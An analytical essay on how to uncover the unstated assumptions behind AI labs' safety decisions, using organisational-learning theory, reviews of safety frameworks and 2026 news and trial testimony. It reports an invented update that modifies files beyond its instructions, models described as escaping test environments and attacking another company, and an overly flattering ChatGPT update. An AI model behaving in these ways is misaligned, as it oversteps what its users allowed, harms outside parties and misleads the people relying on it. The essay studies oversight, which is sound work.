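# Finding the unstated assumptions behind AI developers' safety trade-offs

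## What is a tacit assumption in a safety decision?

A tacit assumption is a belief or value judgement that a decision depends on but that the decision-maker has not stated, whether or not they could. Everyone relies on such assumptions, mostly without harm. They matter more at companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because staff there repeatedly face safety trade-offs, where more safety means giving up time, money, usefulness or competitive position. For example, a team may have to choose between running another week of tests and shipping now. The team's written reasons seldom include every assumption behind its choice, and anyone who wants to criticise that choice or predict the next one needs to know the assumptions left out.

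Labs usually settle such questions in a launch review, the meeting or process in which they decide whether to release a model or an update. The group varies but typically includes researchers who trained the model, a product manager, the staff who tested it for dangerous behaviour, and someone from security, legal or policy. A senior manager or a few executives then sign off. The lab makes these decisions under a safety framework, its published policy on which model capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. When it releases a major model, the lab also publishes a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.

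### The Thursday release

In this invented case, a model update is due on Thursday and passes all the formal tests. Six expert testers have also probed it by hand, and two say it sometimes exceeds its instructions by changing other files when asked to fix one. Nobody has measured how often this happens. Another company launched a competing model yesterday. The lab's written policy requires "acceptable risk" but doesn't define the term in a way that would settle a case like this. The manager in charge approves release on schedule, with extra monitoring.

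The manager's written reason might run to one line: tests passed, concerns noted, monitoring increased. Someone could accept every word of that line and still hold the update back. For approval to make sense, at least five more things have to be true:

- Unease that nobody has measured is weak evidence, too weak to outweigh passed tests.
- Monitoring will catch trouble in time.
- The lab can reverse the release if it has to.
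- Delay would help a rival that is less careful.
- Whatever harm occurs before a reversal is a price worth paying for shipping on Thursday.

The beliefs about monitoring and reversal are assumptions of fact. The lab could check them by looking at how long earlier faults went unnoticed and how quickly engineers withdrew the faulty version. It might find that the belief about reversal is only partly true, since withdrawing the update does not restore the files it has already changed on a customer's machine.

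The claim that the trade-off is worth making is an assumption about values, and no log of past incidents can settle it. The dismissal of the testers' unease rests mostly on an assumption about the standard of proof, namely whether the testers must show that the update is dangerous or the product team must show that it is safe. The worries of two testers out of six look like a minority view if the testers must show danger, but like an unanswered warning if the team must show safety. The belief about the rival is an assumption about what others will do.

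Some assumptions fit more than one category. "Delay helps a less careful rival" contains a forecast about customers, a factual claim about the rival's safety work, and a judgement that harm done by someone else's model should count in this lab's decision. Separating these parts is useful because a manager may have good evidence for one and none for the others.

### Espoused theory and theory-in-use

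Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how professionals act and learn, developed terms for describing this in their 1974 book *Theory in Practice*. *Implications of Argyris & Schon's Theory in Practice* (Gall, 2001) collects the book's main passages for use in teacher education. Argyris and Schön treated deliberate behaviour as the product of a "theory of action" with a fixed form: in situation S, if you intend consequence C, do A, given assumptions a1 to an. In Thursday's decision, S is the finished update, the passed tests, the two worried testers and the rival. C is a timely release without serious harm, and A is approval with extra monitoring. The five bullet points are among the assumptions, which people tend to leave unstated.

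A theory of action comes in two versions. In the passages that Gall quotes, the espoused theory is the account a person usually gives when asked how he would behave. The theory-in-use is the set of rules that an observer can infer from what the person does. The two may differ, and the person may not know whether they do. If asked in general terms, the Thursday manager might say that the lab takes every expert concern seriously, but the approval fits better with a rule that a concern without a number attached does not stop a launch.

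Argyris and Schön (1996) later made the formula more exact in *Organizational Learning II* by separating the values that make C look desirable from the assumptions, or "model of the world", that make it plausible that A will bring C about. A tacit assumption can be either. Values also conflict. The overview *Chris Argyris*, from the education site infed, describes "governing variables", the things a person tries to keep within acceptable limits, and notes that almost any action affects several of them at once. The manager has to consider the schedule, the risk to users, the goodwill of the testers and probably their own standing. How much of one they will give up for another is part of their theory-in-use, which few people have ever written down.

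Argyris and Schön say that an observer must construct a theory-in-use from the pattern of activity, and that several constructions may fit, each of them a hypothesis to test against further observation. One hypothesis about the manager is "if the formal tests pass, ship, and treat hunches as noise". Another is "if a rival has just launched, ship unless a test fails". Both predict Thursday's approval, and their predictions differ only in a week when no rival has launched.

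The five bullet points need the same caution. They are assumptions that would make the choice reasonable, but the manager may have had other reasons, or hardly any. Perhaps the manager was tired, or never thought about reversal. We would need more evidence to show which of these assumptions, if any, guided the choice.

Some of Argyris and Schön's wider claims rest on narrower evidence. They held that nearly all the professionals they studied shared one defensive theory-in-use, which includes trying to win and treating public tests of one's assumptions as intolerably risky. According to *Chris Argyris*, Argyris or his associates did the vast bulk of the research on that model. The distinction between espoused theory and theory-in-use does not depend on the model, because it requires only that what people say can differ from what they do.

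### Assumptions that belong to a group

The people in a launch review share some of the assumptions they take for granted. *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (Schein, 2010) divides a group's culture into three levels by how visible each is to an observer. Artefacts are what a visitor can see and hear, such as offices, meetings, forms and behaviour. Espoused beliefs and values are what members say they stand for and how they justify what they do. Basic assumptions are what members no longer think of as open to question.

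At an AI lab, the launch-review template, the monitoring dashboard and the safety framework document are all artefacts. The framework document belongs here because Schein counts published lists of values and formal descriptions of how an organisation works as artefacts. The commitment to "acceptable risk" is an espoused value. Schein observed that espoused values are often abstract enough to contradict each other, as when a company claims both the highest quality and the lowest cost, and that they leave large areas of behaviour unexplained. "Acceptable risk" has the same problem, since managers who would ship on Thursday and managers who would wait can both endorse it sincerely. Their disagreement comes from a deeper level, perhaps from a conviction, shared by those who would ship, that a release can always be reversed.

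Schein also explained how a belief becomes a tacit assumption. In his example, a manager at a young business with falling sales proposes more advertising, and her colleagues treat the proposal as an opinion they can dispute. If the group tries it and sales repeatedly recover, "advertising works" becomes a shared belief and then an assumption, and members forget that they were ever unsure. The same could happen with extra monitoring. The first time someone suggests it as a substitute for delaying a release, colleagues may object. After five releases without incident, they could come to use it by default whenever a tester is worried, even though those releases may have gone well because nothing was wrong with the updates.

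In *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Schein argued that people drop a solution when it visibly stops working, but keep repeating a response that relieves anxiety because they avoid checking whether the danger is still there. Extra monitoring might be partly such a response, because it makes overruling two colleagues more comfortable whether or not it would catch anything.

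According to the same article, one sign that an observer has reached a basic assumption is that people refuse to discuss it or regard the person who raised it as ignorant or mad. The article also explains that a group develops a strong culture through stable membership and a long shared history. This limits how well the idea applies to AI labs, most of which are young and have hired quickly. A lab may therefore have several sets of assumptions, some of which its engineers, managers and scientists brought from their professions. An analyst who writes "the lab assumes" should be able to say which group in the lab holds the assumption.

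The analyst also cannot work from artefacts alone. Schein warned that outsiders who try to do so will project their own reactions, so that a person who associates informality with slackness sees an informal office as inefficient. Similarly, analysts will infer greed or seasoned judgement from the same one-line record of the Thursday release, depending on whether they distrust or admire AI companies.

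### Why an assumption goes unstated

The idea that people know things they do not say goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1967 that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* discusses his example of recognizing a face. We can pick out a familiar face among a million, but we usually cannot explain how.

The sociologist Harry Collins studied tacit knowledge in physics laboratories. He defined it as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but have not put, or cannot put, into formulae, diagrams or instructions. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes one case. Physicists in Moscow had measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps ringing once it is set vibrating, and for about twenty years no Western group could match their figures. A group in Glasgow succeeded in the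 summer of 1999, after exchanging visits with the Moscow team.

The two worried testers on Thursday may have knowledge of this kind. They have handled many models and something about this one bothers them, but that alone does not make them right. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of a later book by Collins, compares two episodes from physics. Robert Millikan discarded many of his measurements of the electron's charge without giving substantive reasons, and this brought his result closer to the modern value. After two chemists announced cold fusion, many laboratories reported replicating it, but most later withdrew the claim. Expert intuition deserves some weight, and the manager has assumed how much without saying so.

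Collins listed several ways in which knowledge stays unspoken. He was writing about experimental skill, so applying his list to beliefs and values is an analogy, though a fairly close one. Separating four reasons an assumption can go unstated is useful because a method that overcomes one may do nothing about another.

**It is too obvious to mention.** Every engineer in the review may know that the lab can withdraw an update within an hour, so nobody says it, though any of them readily would if asked the right question. Collins uses the term "mismatched salience" for a version of this in which one person does not realise that another needs to be told something, and the other does not know what to ask. An outsider can help by asking naive questions, or by changing one detail ("what if you could not withdraw it?") and seeing whether the answer changes. Schein likewise thought that finding such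 assumptions takes both an insider who holds them and an outsider who asks about them.

**The holder is unaware of it.** Collins's unrecognised knowledge covers the experimenter who does something a certain way without realizing that it matters. The Thursday manager may likewise discount any worry that arrives without a number and not know it. Asking directly is risky, because people tend to produce an answer anyway. Taber reports that Guy Claxton criticized research on children's ideas about science because a child asked about evaporation may make up an explanation on the spot, which the researcher then records as something the child already believed. It is safer to take the manager through a real past decision in detail, or to look for a pattern across many decisions.

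**The holder is withholding it.** What Collins calls concealed knowledge includes tricks of the trade that a scientist would rather not share. Similarly, a manager may know that a rival's launch the day before decided the matter, but prefer to keep that out of the minutes. Taber objects that such knowledge is not tacit for the person who has it, and Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, notes that for Collins himself secrets are tacit only in relation to particular circumstances and relationships. That is a fair point about knowledge, but a withheld belief still counts as a tacit assumption because the decision depends on it and the decision-maker has not stated it. Cleverer questions are little help here. The investigator has to make it safe to speak, or find evidence that nobody prepared for an investigator, such as messages written while the decision was being made.

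The silence may itself rest on an assumption. Schein describes a subordinate who knows his boss's plan will fail but says nothing, because in his culture one never embarrasses a superior. The boss mistakes the silence for indifference. A junior tester who lets the matter drop could similarly give a false impression of agreement.

**The assumption belongs to a group's routine and not to any single person.** Argyris and Schön point out that an observer can decode an organisation's routines even when the people who follow them cannot describe them. Suppose that extra monitoring at the invented lab always lasts three days because the first launch team chose that figure and every later team copied the template. The routine then depends on trouble appearing within three days, and possibly nobody in Thursday's meeting has ever thought about that.

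A safety decision can depend on an assumption that no one holds. Collins's early work on a type of gas laser raised a similar puzzle about knowledge. Scientists who copied working designs built in a short electrical lead without knowing that its length mattered. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that this can hardly be called knowledge of the lead, tacit or otherwise, when nobody seems to have had it. This is less of a problem for assumptions. The lasers depended on the short lead whatever their builders knew, and the Thursday decision depends on the three days in the same way. But it would be wrong to report the three days as something the manager believes in. Interviewing the manager alone would probably not reveal the assumption. An investigator would have to watch the routine in use, compare what several participants think it is for, and trace the template back to whoever first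 wrote it.

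## How far does reading the written policies get you?

The easiest place to start looking for a lab's assumptions is what it publishes. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025. Reviewers usually list what a framework should contain, find the clause in each framework that deals with each item, and either record that the clause exists or score it. The lists and the scoring differ a good deal between reviews.

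### What the reviews measure

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, proposed such policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) looks for nine elements in the twelve frameworks and quotes the relevant passages without grading them. All twelve include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a procedure for updates. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. Nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

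In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the shortfall by adopting practices that their peers already use.

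All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most also used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, so some of the halting conditions METR counted probably leave the halt optional. Stelling and colleagues note that a company without an explicit risk tolerance still has an implicit one, which it sets through its choice of safeguards. This implicit tolerance is part of the company's theory-in-use.

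The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than policy texts. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, including survey responses from five of them. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six domains, using 37 indicators. Anthropic came first overall with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and three companies failed. For safety frameworks alone, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C.

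These grades are hard to interpret. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute published only averages, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- for safety frameworks, although the institute notes that neither has published one and attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation. xAI, which has published a framework, received a D.

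Both groups of reviewers warn that stated commitments may not describe what the companies do. Stelling and colleagues list this as one limit of their method. The institute goes further and calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" because, it says, leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI give reassuring messages that diverge from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. Checking claims about companies' behaviour, including reported departures from policy, requires evidence from outside the frameworks.

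### Clauses that leave the decision to judgement

The gaps in a framework are often more useful than its score for finding tacit assumptions, because anyone applying a vague clause has to add a belief or a value to reach a decision.

In the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that METR quotes, the company promises not to deploy models that reach its "High" capability threshold until the associated risks "are sufficiently minimized". The decision-maker must still decide how much remaining risk is tolerable and how strong the evidence must be that the safeguards have reduced risk to that level.

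Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows the company to justify going ahead partly by arguing that the marginal risk from its own systems is relatively small, given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". To call those risks unavoidable, a decision-maker has to believe that the other systems will exist and be dangerous whatever Anthropic does. If a release from Anthropic makes competitors hurry, some of that risk was avoidable. The argument also depends on a value judgement that adding only a little to a large danger can be acceptable.

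Anthropic did put checks on this argument. When industry-wide risk is high and the company relies on the argument, it must publish what it knows about competitors and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. If the argument plays "a major role", the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Someone still has to decide when a role is major, and the policy assigns judgement calls about interpretation to a designated executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer.

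**A "significant lead".** In an appendix to the same policy, Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment if it is ahead of everyone else with a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment applies when the company has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" and lapses when "we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The decision-maker must make assumptions about how many weeks or months count as significant and how to interpret limited information about rivals. On a literal reading, the commitment doesn't bind the company if it is unsure whether a rival will soon catch up. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether the clause applies and will have to use its "best judgment".

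Developers may use vague wording in good faith. Microsoft explained in its framework that it chose qualitative thresholds because they allow "important flexibility across different models and contexts" while the science is young. A numerical threshold set too early may be based on the wrong measure. But readers can't tell from the finished text whether a term was left vague because nobody knew enough to define it, because the drafters disagreed, or because managers wanted discretion.

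Many decisions also fall outside the frameworks. Most frameworks concentrate on catastrophic dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape control. The file-changing fault in the Thursday update is unlikely to cross any of their thresholds, so a reader may learn almost nothing from the lab's framework about why the manager shipped the update.

### An assumption that became policy

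One belief behind the Thursday release was that delay would help a less careful rival. Anthropic wrote a version of this belief into its policy in February 2026.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original commitment, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outstrips the company's ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Like the other frameworks, it did not define "acceptable", but its summary of the commitment made no exception for competitors' actions.

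In Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also added the conditional commitments about competitors, Risk Reports every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that are "not hard commitments". The goals can be quite specific. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February that by January 2027 its own staff and tools would find ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as outside bounty hunters do. It declared the goal complete in October 2026, based on its own comparison.

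Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. The explanation contains a forecast that others would not stop, a factual belief that they would be less careful, and a judgement that risk to the world matters more than the risk from Anthropic's own models. Critics can now quote and dispute each of these separately.

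Other statements emphasize different reasons. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Firstpost reports that the company's statement to Business Insider cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. These reasons are compatible, but they would lead to different conduct. If the company is guided by the argument in its policy, it should be more willing to delay when its rivals have strong safeguards, but if it mainly fears losing customers, those safeguards should make little difference.

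Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. So an influential employee seems to have doubted the unilateral commitment well before the company dropped it, though this doesn't show whether his doubts affected any decision in the meantime. Karnofsky also argued that the change was smaller than it looked, because Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might remove key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He conceded that the old policy easily gave the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

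A critic who replied to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong rejected that account. The critic had never heard from Anthropic employees that the commitment depended on what other companies did, and argued that the company could have stated such a condition directly. The critic called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard every lab's safety commitments as worthless.

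The critic makes a good point about how the old policy read, and Karnofsky makes a good point about the company's stated power to revise it. Neither point settles what Anthropic's leaders would have done in 2024 if a model had become too capable for its safeguards. Some may have regarded the pause as binding and others as a default they could renegotiate. Interviews at the time might have revealed that difference.

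The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four companies cited conditions about competitors. As more labs act on the belief that nobody else will stop, that belief becomes more accurate. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall collectively.

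Frameworks keep changing, so an analyst has to check which version applied when a lab made a given decision. Anthropic issued four more versions by July 2026. In version 3.1, it stated more clearly that it could pause whenever it saw fit. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. In November, Anthropic was considering another revision to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

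Anthropic then used the freedom it had reserved. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safeguards, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. A reader who took version 3.0 to mean that Anthropic would no longer slow down on its own would have failed to predict this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay announcing the delay, still called a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic may be willing to delay by six weeks but not by six months, though one case cannot establish where its limit lies.

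### Would more detailed policies be enough?

Policies may be vague because they are badly written, and better drafting could reduce the need for interviews and observation. A numerical requirement makes a departure easier to identify than a requirement to keep risk "acceptable", and the developer's explanation for the departure can then reveal a priority. The first version of Anthropic's policy required it to evaluate its models every three months. In a 2024 compliance review, Anthropic reported that its latest evaluations had finished three days late. It said that the extra days had produced better evaluations, and it extended the interval to six months.

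Precise wording can also rule out some interpretations. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, defined as a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the rate at which capabilities improve. Version 3.4 (2026) includes a worked example. If developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, increasing effective scale about 9 × 9 = 81 times.

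A manager can no longer argue over which kind of doubling counts. But under version 3.4 the company can meet this part of the threshold if it "observe[s] or expect[s]" the doubling and finds it "plausible" that automated research accounts for a substantial part of it. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". The day before, it had published a system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that the model did not meet the threshold but called this assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

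Even with a worked numerical example, the threshold still depended on a forecast. Somebody had to decide how confident the company must be before it "expects" a doubling, and how much a forecast should count when the current model falls short. In this case the company declared the threshold met early, which shows that managers can also use their discretion to be cautious. Anthropic had already written in February 2026 that ruling out its earlier threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it drew on a survey of its own staff for one threshold decision.

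More drafting cannot remove this problem entirely. If the company defined "expect" as a probability above 70%, someone would still have to decide whose probability to use and what evidence to base it on, and any rule about that would also need interpreting. But drafting can turn a broad question, such as "how much risk do you accept?", into a narrower one, such as "what would have made you expect a doubling a month earlier?" People can answer the narrower question more easily, and an investigator can compare their answers with forecasts they made at the time.

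The wording of a safety policy can have legal consequences. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of advanced models to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though they add that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. In Europe, companies that sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act agree to define risk tiers that "are measurable". These duties give labs a reason to follow their written policies, but may also lead lawyers to write only what the company is sure it can do.

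A company may explain its thinking in a different document from the one that has legal force. Anthropic calls its scaling policy voluntary and says it addresses laws such as Senate Bill 53 in separate compliance frameworks. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the company's compliance framework is weaker than its scaling policy and contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company. The compliance framework is the document to check for what a regulator could enforce, while the scaling policy is a better source for the company's stated reasoning.

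| Question | What policy review can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| What has the lab promised? | The wording, its date, and how it compares with earlier versions and other labs | Whether staff treat the promise as binding |
| When must the lab act? | Thresholds, deadlines and exceptions | How staff decide that a risk is "acceptable" or a lead "significant" |
| Who decides? | Formal roles and required approvals | Whose view prevails in a launch review |
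| Why did the policy change? | The reasons the company published | Which reasons moved the people who changed it |
| What happens outside the policy's scope? | That the text sets no rule | The assumptions that staff use instead |

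## Do AI labs reason differently from what they say?

In 2026, current and former staff of AI labs described internal decisions in unusual detail, some to reporters and some under oath. Their accounts include one fairly well documented case of executives putting the schedule ahead of a safety concern, a disputed allegation that a model skipped its safety review, and several hints of tacit assumptions that nobody has tested. The cases differ in what went wrong, and not all of them clearly show labs saying one thing and doing another.

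A lab breaches its policy when it doesn't do something a written rule requires. It overrides a concern when the person in charge takes the concern seriously enough to answer it, but openly decides to go ahead for some other reason. The person in charge may instead hold a tacit assumption that makes the concern seem hardly worth weighing.

The Thursday release could have been any of these. If the invented lab's policy had required someone to measure how often the update changed the wrong files, releasing it without that measurement would have been a breach, whatever the manager was thinking. If the manager had told the two testers "you may well be right, but we can't give our rival another week", that would have been an override. If the manager noted their worry and moved on because worries without numbers never count for much, the decision rested on an assumption.

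Breaches, overrides and unstated assumptions require different evidence. To show a breach, an investigator needs the rule that applied at the time and a record of what the lab did. To show an override, they need a record of the concern and the answer to it. They have to infer an assumption, usually from several decisions, and rule out other explanations. The remedies also differ. Stricter enforcement may prevent breaches, but it won't stop a manager who follows every rule from discounting hunches.

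A single decision can fall into more than one category. Someone who openly puts the schedule first may also assume the danger is small, and someone may skip a review because they assume a minor update doesn't need one. Only a breach necessarily contradicts the written policy. An override may be consistent with everything the lab has published, since a policy that requires "acceptable risk" lets managers accept a lot of risk.

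### The emails about monitoring

Months before OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they were worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The New York Times reported the exchange in September 2026. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carried the opening of the article, and DT Next published a longer version.

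This looks like an override. The employees took a specific concern to people who could act on it, and those people replied by citing a competing priority, the release date. The Times wrote that executives "ignored" the employees, which would fit an assumption better, but the reply did give a reason, even if a poor one. The article mentions no written rule that required more monitoring, so it gives no grounds for calling the decision a breach.

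The evidence for the warning is fairly strong because reporters saw the messages, but the evidence for what followed is weaker. The claim that OpenAI added no security protocols comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously, and it is unclear from the article whether reporters read the executives' answer or heard about it. The article also discloses that The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

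OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was committed to safety, took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said OpenAI had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing, and acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security. The article does not quote him explaining the exchange with the two employees.

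The executives' answer shows what they prioritized, but not how dangerous they thought the tests were. They may have assumed that the danger from a model begins at release. If so, they would have seen thin monitoring during a test as a gap in the data, and waiting to fix it would delay the work without protecting anybody. Or they may have known that a test could go wrong but trusted the isolated environment to contain the model. Or they may have seen a real risk and accepted it. Their reported answer fits all three explanations. To choose between them, an investigator would have to ask what the executives expected to happen if monitoring failed.

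Hindsight also makes the warning look more obviously right than it may have looked before the attack. The article doesn't establish that the monitoring the employees wanted would have prevented the attack, and executives at a large company probably receive many warnings that come to nothing. Still, the employees said that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months and that the company dismissed them or acted too slowly each time. A run of such cases would be better evidence of an assumption than one email exchange, if someone could also examine the warnings that executives did act on.

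The same article describes two other episodes that might involve assumptions. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote to them that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. Schein thought people who hold a basic assumption tend to dismiss whoever challenges it, and Stuckey's first reaction looks a little like that. But he may simply have objected to the researchers' methods. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

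In September, the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, reported a bug that could expose a user's ChatGPT conversations on a compromised device. The report sat in OpenAI's official system until one of the researchers directly contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who were all responsive. The delay seems to reflect a poor process for sorting reports more than anyone's beliefs about security.

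Even if the emails do reveal an assumption, it may belong to only a few executives. Employees told the Times that Stuckey and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made many of the day-to-day security decisions and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved. The employees who wrote the emails evidently didn't share the assumption.

In 2025, OpenAI publicly explained why it had released an overly flattering update to ChatGPT even though some expert testers had felt that something was off.

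### What witnesses said in court

In the spring of 2026, a federal jury in Oakland, California, heard Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competing AI company, accused them of breaking promises to keep it a nonprofit. Some of the testimony concerned the Deployment Safety Board, the internal group that reviews OpenAI's new models before release.

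Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified by video that Sam Altman had told her, incorrectly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Harrison Dupré (2026) describes the testimony in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, citing The Verge.

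Tasha McCauley, a former board member, accused Altman of misleading others about whether the model GPT-4 Turbo needed an internal safety review before launch, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, which relays Business Insider. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and contended that Altman had released the model without a review. Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume this was true, and Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer's answer is an opinion about what boards should tolerate and adds no evidence that Altman skipped the review. The judge told jurors that lawyers' questions and statements are not facts, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports.

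If OpenAI's rules required a review and the model didn't get one, this was a breach. Confirming that would require the wording of the rule at the time, because part of the dispute was about whether this model needed a review. According to Murati, Altman told her that lawyers had approved an exemption, which suggests that both of them thought the review would otherwise apply. That makes an honest assumption that the model was too minor to review a less likely explanation. Altman could still have misunderstood the lawyers. If he did mislead her, the testimony doesn't show why. He might have been confident that the model was safe, worried about a deadline, or tired of the review process.

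Another former board member, Helen Toner, testified that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media, the Daily Journal reports. This is harder to classify, because it would be a breach only if a rule required executives to tell the board. Executives may have thought that was unnecessary if they regarded ChatGPT as a routine release, which would be an assumption about what counts as a major decision. Toner saw a broader pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight. The two explanations predict different behaviour, because executives who merely misjudged ChatGPT's importance would be expected to have told the board about launches they knew were important.

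Witnesses can face prosecution for lying under oath, which gives their testimony some weight that an anonymous interview lacks. But lawyers chose the questions and video extracts to win, and most of the witnesses had something at stake. Murati now runs a different AI company. McCauley and Toner had voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and left the board when he came back. OpenAI argued that the suit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

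Altman denied trying to deceive the board and called what had happened "misunderstandings". Jeremy Kolter, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's current board, testified that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety, and that about 200 people there worked on safety. He joined the board in August 2024, after McCauley and Toner had left, so his experience can't confirm or refute what they said about 2023.

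News reports of testimony can also be wrong. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that Murati said Altman was "creating chaos" among executives, while Bloomberg Government reports that she attributed the chaos to Musk. An analyst who wants to rely on a sentence from the trial should find the transcript.

The verdict settled none of these questions. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted this advisory finding and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. Because the jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint, as Fortune (2026) reports, OpenAI's win doesn't show that the safety board reviewed every model. A ruling on the merits might not have shown this either, because Musk's claims concerned a charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The judge had told lawyers that this was "not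 a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026).

### Assumptions that the trial brought into the open

Some of the more useful testimony for finding assumptions came from Brockman, who described a February 2018 meeting at which Musk told staff that he was leaving to build advanced AI at Tesla. According to Brockman, Musk said that catching up was the most important thing and that he would not work on safety, because "if the sheep are dictating safety and the wolves are not, there's no purpose".

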